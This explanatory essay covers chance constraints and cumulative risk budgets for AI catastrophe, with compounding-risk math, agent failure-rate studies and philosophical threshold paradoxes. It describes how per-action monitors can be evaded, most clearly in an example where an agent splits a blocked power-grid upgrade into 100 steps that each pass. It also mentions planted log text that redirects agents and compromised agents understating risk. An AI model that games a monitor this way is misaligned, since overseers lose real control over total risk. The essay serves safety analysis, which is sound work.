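# Chance constraints and cumulative risk budgets for AI catastrophe

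## Replacing "no catastrophe" with a probability limit

A chance constraint requires the probability of a named bad event to stay at or below a stated limit. Operations researchers developed chance constraints in the 1950s for industrial plans that depend on uncertain quantities such as the weather. AI safety researchers now apply them to AI systems that act in the world with little supervision. Nobody can show that an action of a powerful AI system carries no risk of catastrophe, so the instruction "cause no catastrophe" becomes "keep the probability of catastrophe at or below a limit". Under a risk budget, the system's actions use up that limit.

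*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent, a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and change software, repairing a live online service. The agent diagnoses the fault, drafts a patch in a disposable copy of the code and hands parts of the job to other agents. At some point one of them asks for a secret key or for permission to deploy the patch. Most of the steps before that request could do little damage even if they went wrong. Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. The vast majority were low-risk, and only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model Claude rated each call in isolation,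 so the figures don't measure what a series of harmless-looking calls can do together.

Suppose the owner of the service forbids every action that has any chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent then can't deploy the patch. It can't even read a log file, because an attacker may have planted text in it that redirects the agent. Even if the chance of that is one in a billion, the rule forbids reading the file, and the service stays broken. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) addresses the same difficulty for a small automated aircraft that has to avoid a storm and a no-fly zone. It models the disturbances with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose tails never reach zero. A wider margin around the storm lowers the risk but lengthens the route, and no margin rules out a gust strong enough to push the aircraft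 across it. Passengers therefore have to accept some risk, but they can reasonably ask for a cap on it.

Wang counts steps inside a sandbox, such as a copy of the code without network access, as free of risk because outside controls put the specified harm beyond the agent's reach. This assumes that the controls work.

### The constraint and its terms

A *catastrophe* is an outcome so bad and so hard to reverse that even one occurrence counts as failure. An *action* is one step by which an AI system affects the world, such as an answer, a tool call or a deployed change. The *horizon* is the set of actions, or the stretch of time, over which risk is measured. The *per-action risk*, p, is the probability that an action causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened before.

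These definitions leave some choices to whoever applies them. In Wang's scheme, the operator states which harm counts as the catastrophe, and that choice affects which actions are dangerous. If the catastrophe is reading confidential data, then opening the file is itself a dangerous action, not just preparation for one. It must also be clear where an action begins and ends. If an agent receives a permission that lasts an hour, either the risk estimate must cover everything the agent could do in that hour, or each use needs its own estimate. A second attempt is a new action if the first has already reached the outside world. Beyond the definition of p above, Wang also requires the estimate to account for everything known before the action, including the information that led the system to choose it.

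With these terms the chance constraint reads:

> maximize E[V(π)] subject to P(catastrophe within the horizon | π) ≤ δ

Here π (pi) is the policy, the rule the system uses to pick its next action based on what it has seen so far. V(π) is the value of the work done under that policy, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. P(… | π) is the probability of the event if the system follows π. δ (delta) is the total risk limit, the highest tolerated probability of at least one catastrophe within the horizon. "Subject to" means that only policies within the limit are allowed. Wang writes almost the same formula for language-model agents, but subtracts penalties for computing and delay from the value and uses one episode of work, including all the helper agents, as the horizon.

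Suppose δ is one in a million. One policy deploys the patch at once, with a value of 100 and a risk of three in a million. Another tests the patch first, with a value of 90 and a risk of one in two million. A third waits for human approval at every step, with a value of 40 and a risk of one in a hundred million. The first policy exceeds the limit, so it is ruled out regardless of its value. The second is chosen over the third, despite the third's much lower risk, because policies within the limit are compared only on value.

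A designer could also attach a large penalty to catastrophe and let the system weigh it against everything else. Ono and colleagues object that a penalty does not guarantee a limit on the probability of catastrophe. For example, with a penalty of one million points, an extra 1 percent chance of catastrophe lowers the expected score by 10,000 points, so the system will accept that chance whenever doing so gains it more than 10,000 points. The risk it takes therefore depends on the rewards available.

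They raise a similar objection to limits on expected cost. An average loss of one dollar could mean a certain loss of one dollar or a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million. This objection does not apply when the cost records only whether a run ends in catastrophe. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), a paper on finding the rare failures of trained agents, assigns a cost of 1 to a run that ends in catastrophe. If every other run has a cost of 0, the average cost equals the probability of catastrophe, so a limit on expected cost is also a limit on that probability.

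### Individual and joint constraints

An *individual constraint* limits the risk of each action, while a *joint constraint* limits the probability that any action in the horizon causes the event. Suppose the catastrophe is the permanent loss of a hospital's records, and an agent plans to restructure the database and then delete an old backup, each with a risk of 0.0006. An individual constraint of 0.001 allows both actions, but a joint constraint of 0.001 rules out the plan because the probability that either action causes the loss is 0.0006 + 0.9994 × 0.0006, or about 0.0012.

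The answer changes if both dangers come from a single hidden fault, so that either action would destroy the records or neither would. Each action alone still has a probability of 0.0006 of destroying them. But if the restructuring does no harm, the fault is absent and the deletion adds no risk. The total probability stays at 0.0006, so the pair is within the limit. However the two risks are related, the total cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule called the union bound.

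Individual limits are sometimes stricter than a joint limit. If one action carries a risk of 0.0009 and another carries a risk of 0.00005, the pair satisfies a joint limit of 0.001, but an individual limit of 0.0005 on each would forbid the first action.

The aircraft planner of Ono and colleagues uses several joint constraints, each limiting the probability of failure across all the moments it covers. In their example, a passenger flies from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic area. The probability of failing at any part of that itinerary must stay below 1 percent, and the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone at any time must stay below 0.0001 percent. The second limit is ten thousand times tighter, and because the limits are separate, the risk allowed for missing the scenic area cannot be spent on flying into a storm.

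### From heating oil to AI alignment

*Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) traces the method to Standard Oil of New Jersey, which needed a plan for making, storing and distributing heating oil when demand depended on the weather. A first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game who knew the company's plan and chose the worst possible reply, but the modellers found this unrealistic. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but in some weather demand would exceed what it could supply, as had already happened several times. The modellers therefore looked for a way to write the policy as a rule that holds "almost all, but not all, the time". Charnes and Cooper set out the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) as a way to find decision rules for planning over time under uncertainty.

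The joint form came from Miller and Wagner's *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965), which constrains the probability that several random conditions all hold. The paper showed that, under certain restrictions, a planner can rewrite such a problem without random elements. The rewritten problem often lacks concavity, a property most solution methods rely on, but taking a logarithm restores it for one important class of problems.

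The same formula applies to AI, but the exceptions it permits differ in kind. When Standard Oil ran short, extraordinary measures from outside the company relieved the crisis, but no comparable help would be available after a catastrophe as defined above.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, introduced the problem to AI alignment in his May 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes*. He defines a catastrophe as an event so terrible that people would not tolerate it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Machine learning normally improves a system by correcting its errors, but here the first error in real use is already a failure.

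In Christiano's learning problem, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle, meaning a reliable judge, can say whether any transcript is catastrophic, even one that no episode produced. In real use there is no time to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means immediate failure. A learning method is judged by its probability of catastrophic failure and by its total reward assuming no such failure occurs. Christiano reports both and sets no limit on the first, whereas a chance constraint uses similar quantities but fixes the limit δ and then asks for as much value as possible.

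Christiano also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Zero risk is then attainable in principle, and the danger is that the learner may fail to find a safe policy. Ono and colleagues' aircraft has no such policy. A commenter on the post pointed out that if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophe no matter how the agent behaves. Either the environment must have limits, or the oracle must also judge the agent's decisions. Christiano leans toward judging decisions, since he would call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could fairly be expected to handle. A freak disaster that no sensible decision could have prevented would therefore not count, but it would count under the outcome-based definition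 used here, and its probability would have to fit within δ.

A designer with unlimited calls to the oracle could search every possible environment for catastrophic behaviour and train it away. That search grows exponentially, so Christiano proposes using a second AI system to search for bad cases, a method called adversarial training. He expects it to need help from other techniques. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) addresses the same problem of performing well on average while avoiding a catastrophic failure, and acknowledges that preventing every failure may be beyond current techniques. Because very low failure rates are also hard to measure, the paper uses two proxies, the failure rate on cases built to provoke failure and the difficulty of finding a new case that causes failure.

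### What a usable limit has to fix

To apply the formula, an operator must choose the event, the time horizon, the unit that carries the risk, the limit δ, and the source of the probability estimate. The event comes first because the limit controls only what the event's definition covers. Wang's guarantee, for instance, depends on the definition including all material harms from the deployment. Defining the event by outcomes rather than by bad decisions would also change the probability for the same system.

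A probability limit can easily leave vague what period it covers and what unit it applies to. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which borrows its method from insurance, takes the single action as the unit and prices each one before it happens. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, show that checking each action separately can miss the combined risk. They simulate fifty purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000, for an owner who tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. When a price alert prompts many of the agents to buy at once, every purchase passes its own check, yet the fleet exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Their budget counts money at risk, whereas a chance constraint would count the probability of one event, but both raise the question of who holds the limit. They use separate accounts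 for the agent, its workflow and the owner of the whole fleet. The budgets also renew after a set period, with a short period to restrain sudden bursts and a longer one to restrain sustained campaigns.

AI companies seldom state a probability limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On that basis, they expect a company to express the most risk it will accept as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining such a tolerance, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which specified safeguards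 become mandatory. These thresholds may well be easier to test than a probability, but they don't specify how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

Applying a probability limit requires an estimate of the risk. Wang warns that a score from a trained monitoring model does not by itself establish that an action's risk lies below the stated figure. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do not let the agent decide how much of the risk budget an action uses, since a compromised agent could understate it. They admit that if these amounts are wrong, real losses can exceed the recorded total even when the accounts balance. Charnes and colleagues' original general definition avoids the problem by assuming that the joint distribution of the random quantities is known. An oil company can estimate much of that distribution from past winters, but there are no past cases to count for a catastrophe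 that has never happened.

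## How small risks add up over many actions

Suppose an operator has a reliable estimate of each action's risk. The total risk limit δ covers the whole horizon, which may contain millions of actions, so the operator still needs to know how these risks combine.

### The compounding formula

In the simplest case every action carries the same per-action risk p. The system gets through the first action without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. Since p already assumes that nothing has gone wrong before, the system also gets through the second with probability 1 − p, and through both with probability (1 − p)². After n actions:

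> P(at least one catastrophe in n actions) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n actions independently carries a risk p of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np when np is small. Multiplying out (1 − p)^n gives 1 − np plus a correction of at most (np)²/2, so the total risk lies between np − (np)²/2 and np. For a million actions that each carry a one-in-a-billion risk, np is 0.001, and the approximation is off by at most one part in two thousand.

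| Per-action risk p | n = 10^6 | n = 10^8 | n = 10^10 | n = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10^-11 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 10^-10 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.999% |
| 10^-9 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
| 10^-8 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| 10^-7 | 9.5% | 99.995% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| 10^-6 | 63% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

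The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent wherever p = 1/n and n is large, because the chance of no catastrophe, (1 − 1/n)^n, approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. A one-in-a-million risk taken a million times is therefore more likely than not to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls falls in the first column. To keep the total risk over that many calls at 1 percent, each call could carry a risk of only about one in a hundred million.

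### The union bound and dependence

The formula requires the risk to stay at p for as long as no catastrophe has happened. The union bound makes no such assumption. For any events A₁ to Aₙ:

> P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

The probability that at least one of these events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To prove this, let N be the number of events that happen, and let S be 1 if at least one happens and 0 otherwise. S never exceeds N, so the average of S cannot exceed the average of N. The average of S is the probability that at least one event happens. The average of N is the sum of the separate probabilities, because averages add up whether or not the events are related.

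When 1,000 actions each have a probability of 10^-4 of causing the catastrophe, as judged before the first one, the total risk depends on how the individual risks are related. If they are independent, the total is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 percent. If at most one action can cause the catastrophe, the total is exactly 10 percent. This would be the case when opening 1,000 files if there were a 10 percent chance that an attacker had planted a single trap among them, with each file equally likely to hold it. If all the danger comes from a single hidden fault, as in the hospital example, either every action would cause the catastrophe or none would, so the total risk is only 0.01 percent.

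The average number of harmful actions is 0.1 in all of these cases. An operator who knows only the risk of each action can conclude that the total risk lies between 0.01 and 10 percent, and has to plan for 10 percent, the union bound. If the actions are independent, this bound is only slightly above the actual total of about 9.5 percent. If they share a fault, as copies of the same model may, it overstates the total a thousandfold.

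Dependence also changes the per-action risk as the work proceeds. With the single trap, each harmless file slightly raises the chance that the next one is the trap, from 1 in 10,000 for the first file to 1 in 9,001 for the last.

### Risk that changes over time

Statisticians who study how long things last call this kind of conditional risk a *hazard*. They often model a changing hazard with the Weibull curve, which gives the probability of surviving to time t as exp(−(t/s)^k). The scale s sets the typical survival time, and the shape k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1) over time.

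Over long periods, the total risk depends heavily on the shape parameter k. If the risk on the first day is 1 percent and the hazard is constant (k = 1), the risk over 100 days is 63 percent. If the hazard falls over time with k = 0.6, the 100-day risk is about 15 percent, and if it rises with k = 1.5, the risk is over 99.99 percent. A hazard might fall because engineers repair faults after near misses, or rise because attackers learn how a system works.

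The hazard in pooled data can also fall because the riskier tasks fail early, even if the risk within each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10 percent risk of failure at each step and the other half have a 0.1 percent risk. Across all tasks, about 5 percent of runs fail at the first step. By the fifty-first step, nearly all the surviving runs are on the low-risk tasks, and the failure rate is about 0.15 percent.

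Over infinitely many actions, lasting safety requires the risk per action to fall, but a falling risk may not be enough. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be the risks of successive actions, all below 1. The probability that no catastrophe ever happens is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is above zero only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

Because 1 − x never exceeds e^(−x), the probability of surviving n actions with risks p₁, …, pₙ is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the system has a positive probability of surviving forever. From some action onward, the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so by the union bound the system survives all of them with probability above one half. It also has a positive probability of reaching that point, and the product of the two probabilities is positive.

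If the risks of successive actions are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the probability of surviving forever is one half. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each risk is still smaller than the last, but the sum is infinite. The probability of surviving n actions is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero as n grows. A constant risk, however small, also has an infinite sum, so the probability of survival again tends to zero.

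Even if the risks of individual actions sum to infinity, the total risk can be small over the periods people plan for. For example, if the risk of the i-th action is one in a million divided by i, catastrophe is certain eventually, but the total risk over the first 10^18 actions is only about 0.004 percent.

### Three arguments that rest on compounding

Yann LeCun has long argued that today's language models are "doomed" because their errors accumulate. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, lets e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. If e is 0.1 percent, an answer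 of 1,000 tokens would be correct only 37 percent of the time. LeCun considers this unfixable without a major redesign. He was still presenting the argument at New York University in September 2025, PPC Land reported.

The formula requires a constant error rate and no recovery. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to short words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect at the first step, but even the best model in this test completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

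The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so a mistake made further mistakes more likely. For these models, it would be too optimistic to assume that the error rate at the first step stays constant. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, did not show this effect. GPT-5, the best of them, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the runner-up carried out 432.

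LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the model does not recover from errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and permanent, especially when a verifier checks the output. A model that notices and corrects a false step in a proof can still reach a correct answer. By contrast, *LEAD* (2026) attributes failures on long puzzles made of simple steps to errors that compound as the model carries out the steps, and treats breaking the task into parts as necessary for stable performance.

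The formula suits catastrophes better than it suits text, because a catastrophe by definition allows no recovery. But p is then the probability that an action causes the catastrophe. This may be far smaller than the probability that the action contains a mistake, because people or software can catch many mistakes before they do lasting harm.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, makes a similar argument about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every domain. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he grants that mathematical verification could raise confidence in a system to 99.9 percent, and higher with more resources, but never to 100. If the system makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, he still expects a failure because "there is always a bug." He compares lasting control of such a system to a perpetual motion machine and adds that humanity would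 get no second chance.

A system that makes a billion decisions a second for a century makes about 3 × 10^18 decisions. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, the average risk per decision must be at most about 3 × 10^-21, which is too low for any test to establish by counting failures. But the number of decisions matters only if each one adds a new chance of catastrophe. Suppose the missing 0.1 percent is doubt about whether the safety proof is sound, and a sound proof rules out the catastrophe. Then the total risk is at most 0.1 percent, however many decisions the system makes.

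Yampolskiy's best reply is that the system will change. He expects it to learn, rewrite its own code and face hostile people, so a proof about the current version may not cover later ones. If each year's version adds a new 0.1 percent risk, the total over a century is 9.5 percent. If that added risk halves every year, the total never exceeds 0.2 percent. His conclusion therefore depends on new risk arriving faster than verification can reduce it. He also argues from bugs to catastrophes, because he thinks a more capable system does proportionately more damage when it fails, but many bugs in a very capable system could still be harmless.

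The position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Developers can exclude plainly dangerous actions, so Osogami treats each remaining action as harmless in normal circumstances. But nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of actions chosen to achieve a goal will be safe in combination. Under the rule, agents may take T consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low existential risk, whatever the starting situation. An agent that reaches the limit consults a human and continues only under supervision.

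Developers would submit the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the safety evidence to a regulator. They could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and leave out the agent's internal reasoning. Osogami would limit the size of the graph that links the actions of several agents working together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

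Osogami is concerned that earlier actions can change the situation and make a later one dangerous, so the argument does not rely on actions being independent. If each action were harmless whatever came before it, a million of them would be harmless too. The rule assumes that one more action adds only a little risk and that a human check returns the situation to normal. The evidence it requires soon becomes impossible to collect by trying every case, because an agent with 100 possible actions has 10^20 possible sequences of length ten. The rule also limits the length of each run but not the number of runs. If each run carries a risk of one in a million, a million independent runs carry a total risk of 63 percent, however short they are.

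### Failure rates in agent tasks

Data on AI agents' performance could show whether their failures compound at a constant rate. The largest set of such data comes from the research organisation METR, which timed people on software and research tasks and then ran AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the agent completes it half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that the agents' results on METR's 170 tasks follow from a constant chance of failure for every minute a human would need. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

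Under Ord's model, the 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. His curves have one adjustable parameter and METR's have two, but they fitted roughly as well overall. He made no formal statistical comparison and claimed only that the failure rate was roughly constant. He took the fit to suggest that tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

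*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time is a quarter to a sixth of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the failure rate were constant over a task, the ratio would be about a third. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis that the rate is constant. A new analysis had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, which would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

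Mixing tasks of different difficulty complicates that conclusion. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, a constant hazard within each task looks like a falling hazard across all of them. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when the usual curve of success against task length suggests a falling hazard, a hazard that rises within every task could have produced the same curve.

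Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard is constant, falling or rising. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task. The single 60-minute success is more likely than the two 30-minute successes if the hazard falls during a task, and less likely if it rises. Zhao applied this test to two overlapping releases of METR's data, with about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. The results did not show a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, they pointed to a rising hazard for each of the five most capable models. In the newer release, the evidence of a rising hazard depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

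Even the results for the older release assume that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and neither assumption can be checked with the data. The difficulty of the tasks for agents may grow faster than the time they take people. An experiment can avoid this problem by varying the length of a single kind of task, as some of the tests in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) do. Across 10,664 runs, the constant-rate curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The constant-rate curve was compared only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, so a slowly changing hazard could have been mistaken for a constant one.

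This evidence is a weak guide to the probability of catastrophe. METR's dataset is too small to measure horizons reliably even at 95 percent success, while a total risk limit might be one in a million. Extrapolating does not help. Ord notes that two curves fit the same data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time differ by a factor of 20.

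Task failure and catastrophe are also different events. Most failed tasks harm nobody, and an agent that deletes a company's backups to free up disk space may still pass its test. METR's tasks involve no other agents and can all be scored automatically, so they leave out many of the situations in which an agent could do serious damage. Greater reliability can increase the danger, because a better agent can reach an irreversible step in the third hour of a task where a weaker one would have got stuck in the first five minutes.

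## Why acceptable actions can form an unacceptable sequence

As in the hospital example, an operator who limits each action separately can approve every step of a plan whose total risk is unacceptable. Moral philosophers met the same problem in applying absolute prohibitions to risky acts. An absolute prohibition forbids a kind of act however much good it would do. Kant, for example, held that people must always keep their promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, principles that philosophers work out for cases with known outcomes are often hard to extend to uncertain ones. The principle "cause no catastrophe" raises this difficulty when an action only risks a catastrophe.

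### Three ways to extend a prohibition to risk

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, identifies three rules that a believer in absolute prohibitions might adopt for an act that has a probability p of being of the forbidden kind.

Under *zero tolerance*, the act is wrong whenever p is above zero. But almost any act has some chance of belonging to almost any kind. Whatever you do today might break a promise you made years ago and have forgotten, so someone who took this view of promises could do nothing. The coding agent could do nothing either, since it could not even read a log file that an attacker might have tampered with.

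Under *maximal tolerance*, the prohibition applies only when p is exactly 1, and at any lower probability a large enough benefit can justify the act. Since hardly anything is certain, the prohibition would almost never apply. An AI system that followed this rule could accept a 99 percent chance of catastrophe if the benefit were large enough.

A *threshold* rule sets a probability t between 0 and 1 and lets a large enough benefit justify an act only if the act's risk is below t. An individual chance constraint is a rule of this type. Huemer objects that such a rule can allow each of two acts but forbid doing both.

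### The threshold paradox

Jackson and Smith (2006) illustrate the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with an example that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless a marksman shoots that skier dead. The marksman believes that one ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims but must never kill a person who endangers them by accident. The marksman can't tell whether either skier knows about the danger.

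Suppose t is 10 percent, and each skier independently has a 9 percent chance of being innocent. The rule then allows the marksman to shoot either skier. But shooting both would kill at least one innocent person with probability 1 − 0.91², or about 17 percent, so the rule forbids shooting both. The contradiction follows from five claims:

1. An act is permissible if its chance of being of the forbidden kind is below t and its benefits are large enough.
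2. Shooting the first skier meets this condition whether or not the marksman shoots the second.
3. Shooting the second skier meets it whether or not the marksman shoots the first.
4. If you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both.
5. Shooting both skiers carries a risk above t, so it is impermissible.

Huemer calls the principle that permissions combine in this way "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". It applies only when each action is permissible whether or not the other is performed. Suppose a bomb-disposal worker can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both wires detonates it. She may cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone, so the principle does not apply to her. The skiers' case is different because shooting one skier does not change the effects of shooting the other.

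If the skiers were partners and either both or neither knew about the danger, the total risk would stay at 9 percent and the rule would allow both shots.

Jackson and Smith also consider a case where the marksman can kill both skiers with one bullet. That single shot has a 17 percent risk, so the rule forbids it. Yet the same rule allows two separate shots that kill the same people with the same chance of error.

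Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that other kinds of threshold have the same problem. The proof covers any rule that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, and that allows some risks and forbids others. Such a rule must set a fixed limit, whether on the probability of harm, the average harm or the spread of outcomes. Given enough risky choices, a series of acts that are each within the limit can add up to a prospect that the rule would forbid as a single act.

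### A task split into 100 steps

Suppose an AI agent has to replace the control software of a regional electricity grid, and the catastrophe is a months-long blackout. The operator's monitor approves any action whose risk of causing that blackout is at most one in 100,000. The agent first proposes to upgrade all 100 substations with one command. The risk is one in 20,000, five times the limit, so the monitor blocks it.

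The agent then proposes to upgrade one substation at a time. Each step carries a risk of one in two million, a twentieth of the limit, so the monitor approves all 100. The total risk is still about one in 20,000. A planner that happens to work in small steps, with no intent to deceive, would get the same approvals.

Splitting a task can make it safer if the agent checks the result of each step and stops at the first sign of trouble. But the monitor would approve the 100 steps even if the agent ran them back to back without checking any results.

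A stricter limit on each action does not solve the problem. If the operator lowers the limit to one in ten million, the monitor blocks the 100 steps but approves 1,000 smaller ones that each carry a risk of one in 20 million. As long as the work can be divided further, small enough steps will pass any limit above zero. The stricter limit would also block many one-off actions that add little to the total risk.

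### Why small chances still count

A risk of one in two million may still be worth worrying about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit lists ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral reasoning. He accepts that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it could affect a very large number of people or when they will take it a very large number of times.

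Parfit gives the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance a day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. The engineers then take that chance 100,000 times a day, or a million times in ten days. If the failures are independent, the probability of a catastrophe within ten days is 63 percent.

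*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) shows that ignoring small probabilities also makes decisions depend on how one divides the possibilities. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, want to test identical missiles, and both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray, and both commanders ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3 percent. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. He can't ignore that possibility, so he isn't allowed to run the test. If Doris's missile goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians inside and the other with 101. Each building has a 0.2 percent chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and fires.

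Someone could use the same method to divide even a very large risk into possibilities small enough to ignore. A safety reviewer makes this mistake by listing fifty ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe and crossing out every one whose probability is below some cut-off. Barrington proposes comparing the limit with the total probability that the act violates the duty in any way. This corrects Doris's reasoning but does not stop the grid agent, because each of the 100 steps still passes when the monitor judges it alone.

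Barrington's vaccine example shows a different problem. A clinician who ignores risks below one in 500,000 must choose between a dose with a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient and another with a one-in-a-million chance. Both risks fall below the cut-off, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the safer dose. The chance constraint has the same fault if we compare policies within the limit only by the value of their work.

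Barrington's own theory, Filtered Maximization, first rules out acts with too much expected wrongdoing. It then compares the remaining acts on their full expected value, which includes the harm of any wrong they might do. An operator could copy this by keeping δ as a hard limit and also subtracting the expected harm of a catastrophe from the value of the work. The system would then choose the safer of two equally useful policies within the limit.

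### Limiting the whole sequence

The most direct way to resolve the paradox is to apply the threshold to sequences as well as to single acts. The marksman may then shoot the second skier only if the first is still alive, so whether one shot is permissible can now depend on whether the other takes place. A joint chance constraint similarly limits the total risk from an AI system's sequence of actions. In the grid example, the first 20 steps use up the whole limit of one in 100,000, and the monitor blocks the twenty-first. The operator should assess the full plan before it begins, because a grid with a fifth of its substations upgraded may be more dangerous than one with all or none upgraded.

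Huemer rejects this solution because a limit on the whole sequence would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice in a large society. He uses trials rather than skiers as his example because many absolutists would allow the killing of an innocent threat, while few would dispute the ban on punishing the innocent. Suppose courts punish a defendant only when the probability of innocence is below one thousandth of t. If t is 1 percent, the chance of a mistake in each conviction must be below one in 100,000, which seems more than cautious enough. If the chance is usually close to that figure, the total risk of convicting an innocent person reaches t after about a thousand convictions, and a million convictions almost certainly include an innocent person.

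Huemer also asks whose past risks count. If a jury must count the risks all other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises towards certainty as more trials are held. If it counts only its own, the standard depends on who is on the jury. One jury could convict at 95 percent confidence, while another might need 99 percent because it had already convicted someone who had a 4 percent chance of being innocent. Even members of the same jury could need different standards.

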